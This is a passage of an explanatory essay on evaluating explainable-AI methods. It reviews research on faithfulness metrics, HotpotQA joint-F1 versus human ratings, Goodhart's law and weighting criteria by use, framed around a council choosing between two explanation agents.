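Saifullah and colleagues examined the two metrics that agreed with none of the others, monotonicity and infidelity, and judged them unreliable for this purpose. Monotonicity gives only a yes or a no, and a little noise can turn a yes into a no, so most explanations scored zero. Infidelity gave nearly every method almost the same score.

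The agreement among the other metrics is encouraging, but they may agree partly because they work in similar ways. They all grouped features the same way and replaced removed features with the same values. Occlusion, which Saifullah and colleagues judged the most faithful method overall, also works by replacing parts of the input and measuring the change in output, so some of its success may come from its resemblance to the tests.

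High scores also didn't settle which explanation to believe. The three best methods overall were occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention. When one of the models sorted scanned documents by type, raw attention indicated that it relied mostly on the image of the page, while integrated gradients indicated that it relied mostly on the text.

Even simplicity was hard to measure consistently. Three of the four metrics of an explanation's complexity agreed moderately with each other (0.54 to 0.66), but the fourth had little or no relation to them.

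### Scores that don't match people's ratings

Agreement between metrics doesn't show that high scores help readers. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tested whether they do on HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia. Each system must also pick out the sentences that support its answer, as its explanation. The leaderboard ranks systems by "joint-F1", which measures how closely their answers and sentences match those in a reference set made by people.

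One question is about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. A reader needs one sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another that gives the Kalahari's area. A system answered correctly but, as its explanation, picked the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Half of the sentences it picked were right, and it found half of those it needed, so its explanation scores 0.5, even though a reader can't check the answer without the missing sentence about the Kalahari's area.

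Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate ten real systems and five artificial ones, five people per system. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. Earlier studies of written explanations had found even weaker correlations. In one, the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at 0.39 with human ratings, while two kinds of human rating correlated at 0.82 with each other.

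One artificial system gave the reference answers with the reference sentences, so its joint-F1 was perfect, but seven of the ten real systems got higher usability ratings. A second artificial system gave the reference answers with every sentence from the articles, about 41 on average. Its joint-F1 was only 0.12, but people rated its usability at 86 out of 100, compared with 83 for the perfect system. With five raters per system, a three-point gap means little, but people clearly didn't see the large difference that would appear on the leaderboard.

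The mismatch between joint-F1 and human ratings shows that joint-F1 is a poor substitute for asking people, but asking people may not be enough either. Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful and study only how people perceive them, and the vehicle experiments showed that people can prefer a display that doesn't improve their decisions.

### A score can wear out

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing joint-F1 with human ratings for systems submitted in successive 12-month periods. The correlations were moderate at first, then weakened, and some became negative. The researchers attribute this to developers increasingly building systems to score well on joint-F1.

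This may well be right, but the evidence is limited because there were only ten real systems, with just a few in each period. Competition could also have left the later systems close together near the top of the leaderboard, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody was exploiting the score.

The risk is still serious for the council, because a minimum score in the contract would give every bidder a reason to improve the score instead of the explanations. Schuff and colleagues recommend regularly testing any automatic score against people's responses, and using several scores because exploiting all of them at once is harder.

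### Which disagreements could better instruments cure?

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement between metrics.

Researchers may have different concepts of what they are measuring. One might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, while another might call it faithful if removing the features it names lowers the model's score. Neither can resolve the disagreement by running their own test more carefully, because they disagree about which facts about the model are relevant.

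People may also share a concept but specify it differently. In the bankruptcy example, two testers agree that a reason must be true of the model's behaviour but interpret "missed payment" as different claims.

Finally, people may agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect indicators of it. Two programs that estimate the same Shapley values from different random samples will give slightly different results, even though there is one right answer.

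Better instruments can resolve only the disagreement that comes from imperfect indicators. Researchers can take larger samples, remove sources of noise and check whether the results converge. When the specifications differ, better instruments would only measure the difference more precisely, and someone has to decide which claim matters for the intended use. When the disagreement comes from rival concepts of faithfulness, researchers have to argue about what faithfulness is.

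Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight faithfulness tests they examined differ mainly in specification. They note, however, that the choice of replacement values for removed features could be part of either the specification or the instrument, depending on the setting.

DoX has problems with both its ratings and its specification. A better language model might fix the errors in the ratings, but it would not settle which aspects to include, because different lists cover different things. Better software would also not make DoX agree with an index of company disclosures, which measures something else.

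### Two agents that swap places

Suppose the council can measure faithfulness and brevity well, and has two agents left on its shortlist. On a scale from 0 to 1, Agent A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for brevity, while Agent B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If w is the weight on faithfulness, their overall scores are:

A = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w)

B = 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w)

With equal weights, B scores higher than A, 0.70 to 0.65. If faithfulness gets 70% of the weight, A scores higher, 0.75 to 0.66. They tie when faithfulness gets 4/7 of the weight, or about 57%.

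The council could try to base the weights on evidence. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 explainable AI researchers and practitioners, and 32 crowd workers with financial investments who represented end-users. Each person rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5 for several uses of an explanation. Liao and colleagues suggest turning these ratings into weights and calculating a separate overall score for each use.

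The table below converts the average ratings for faithfulness and "compactness" (brevity) into weights by dividing each rating by the sum of the two. For auditing, the ratings were 4.66 and 2.84, which add up to 7.50, so faithfulness gets 4.66 ÷ 7.50, or 62% of the weight.

| Use, and whose ratings | Weight on faithfulness | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a system, both groups | 62% | **0.71** | 0.68 |
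| Finding out what a system can do, both groups | 53% | 0.67 | **0.69** |
| Supporting decisions, experts | 56% | 0.68 | **0.69** |
| Supporting decisions, end-users | 60% | **0.70** | 0.68 |

Agent A is better for auditing, and Agent B is better for a first look at what the system can do. For supporting decisions, which is what the council's clerks need, the winner depends on whether the council uses the experts' ratings or the end-users'. The experts' result also depends on how the survey numbered its answers. If it had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, faithfulness would get 58% of the weight and Agent A would win.

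A buyer who saw only one of these four rows would learn that one agent had "won", but the margins are small, and the four rows together show that the agents are close.

### Choosing criteria by use

The survey is more useful for deciding what to measure than for calculating a total. Respondents rated faithfulness the most important property overall, and by a clear margin for auditing. But when they imagined finding out what a system could do, they rated ease of understanding slightly higher. They also rated completeness much more important for auditing (4.28) than for supporting a decision (3.34), probably because an auditor has to understand the whole system and a decision-maker usually has one case to settle.

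Both groups also rated two less familiar criteria highly: whether an explanation conveys how uncertain the system is, and whether it states its own limits, such as when it doesn't apply. Liao and colleagues point out that few explanation methods support either. A total based only on the criteria researchers usually measure would leave both out.

The experts' ratings varied with the purpose of the explanation, but not detectably with the field (lending, hiring, medicine, criminal justice or investment). This suggests the council could learn more from a hospital that audits its AI than from another council that uses AI for something else. But only about seven experts considered each field, so the survey could easily have missed a difference between fields. The experts were also giving opinions about imagined tasks, and these opinions may be a poor guide to what would help people do the tasks.

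The council could use these results to set a separate minimum for each criterion. For example, it might reject any agent that scores below 0.8 for faithfulness, which would rule out Agent B. It would have to defend the figure of 0.8, but an agent couldn't make up for false reasons by being brief.

Schuff and colleagues offer a way to rank systems without weights or minimums. A system ranks first if no other system beats it on one score while at least matching it on the rest. When they applied this to six measures of how people responded to the 15 HotpotQA systems, eight systems tied for first. One of them gave random answers alongside the correct supporting sentences, but no other system was both as quick and as easy to check. A buyer using this method can therefore be left with a long shortlist that includes a system with useless answers.

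### One number for one use

Defenders of a single score can accept all of this and reply that the problem is trying to cover every use at once. Schuff and colleagues themselves argue that explanation quality can be assessed objectively within a suitable group of users, because similar people respond to explanations in similar ways. A single score can therefore be valid if the council chooses one group and one task.

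In the medical trials, the number of correct diagnoses per 100 patients combines over-reliance and under-reliance into one score. Nobody has to choose the weights, because they follow from how often the system is right. The council could similarly give its clerks 200 past applications with known correct outcomes, have each agent make and explain a recommendation, and count how many applications the clerks decide correctly in the three minutes they normally have.

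A plain count gives the same weight to a permit wrongly refused and a permit wrongly granted. If the council thinks wrongly refusing a disabled resident is ten times as bad as wrongly granting a permit, it can count each wrongful refusal ten times. This is still a choice of weights, but councillors can defend it in public by pointing to the harm each error does. They would find it much harder to justify giving 57% of a score to faithfulness.

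This is a good reply, and the council should probably choose its agent this way. But the score would be valid only for those clerks, that task and that version of the agent. The council would also need fresh applications for each new test so that vendors couldn't train for the old ones. The score wouldn't protect applicants from false reasons, since an explanation can improve a clerk's decisions without being faithful, so the council would have to test faithfulness separately before copying the agent's reasons into refusal letters. A hospital choosing between the same agents would have to repeat the test with its own staff and cases. The reply therefore justifies using a single score for one purchase, but not for ranking the whole market.
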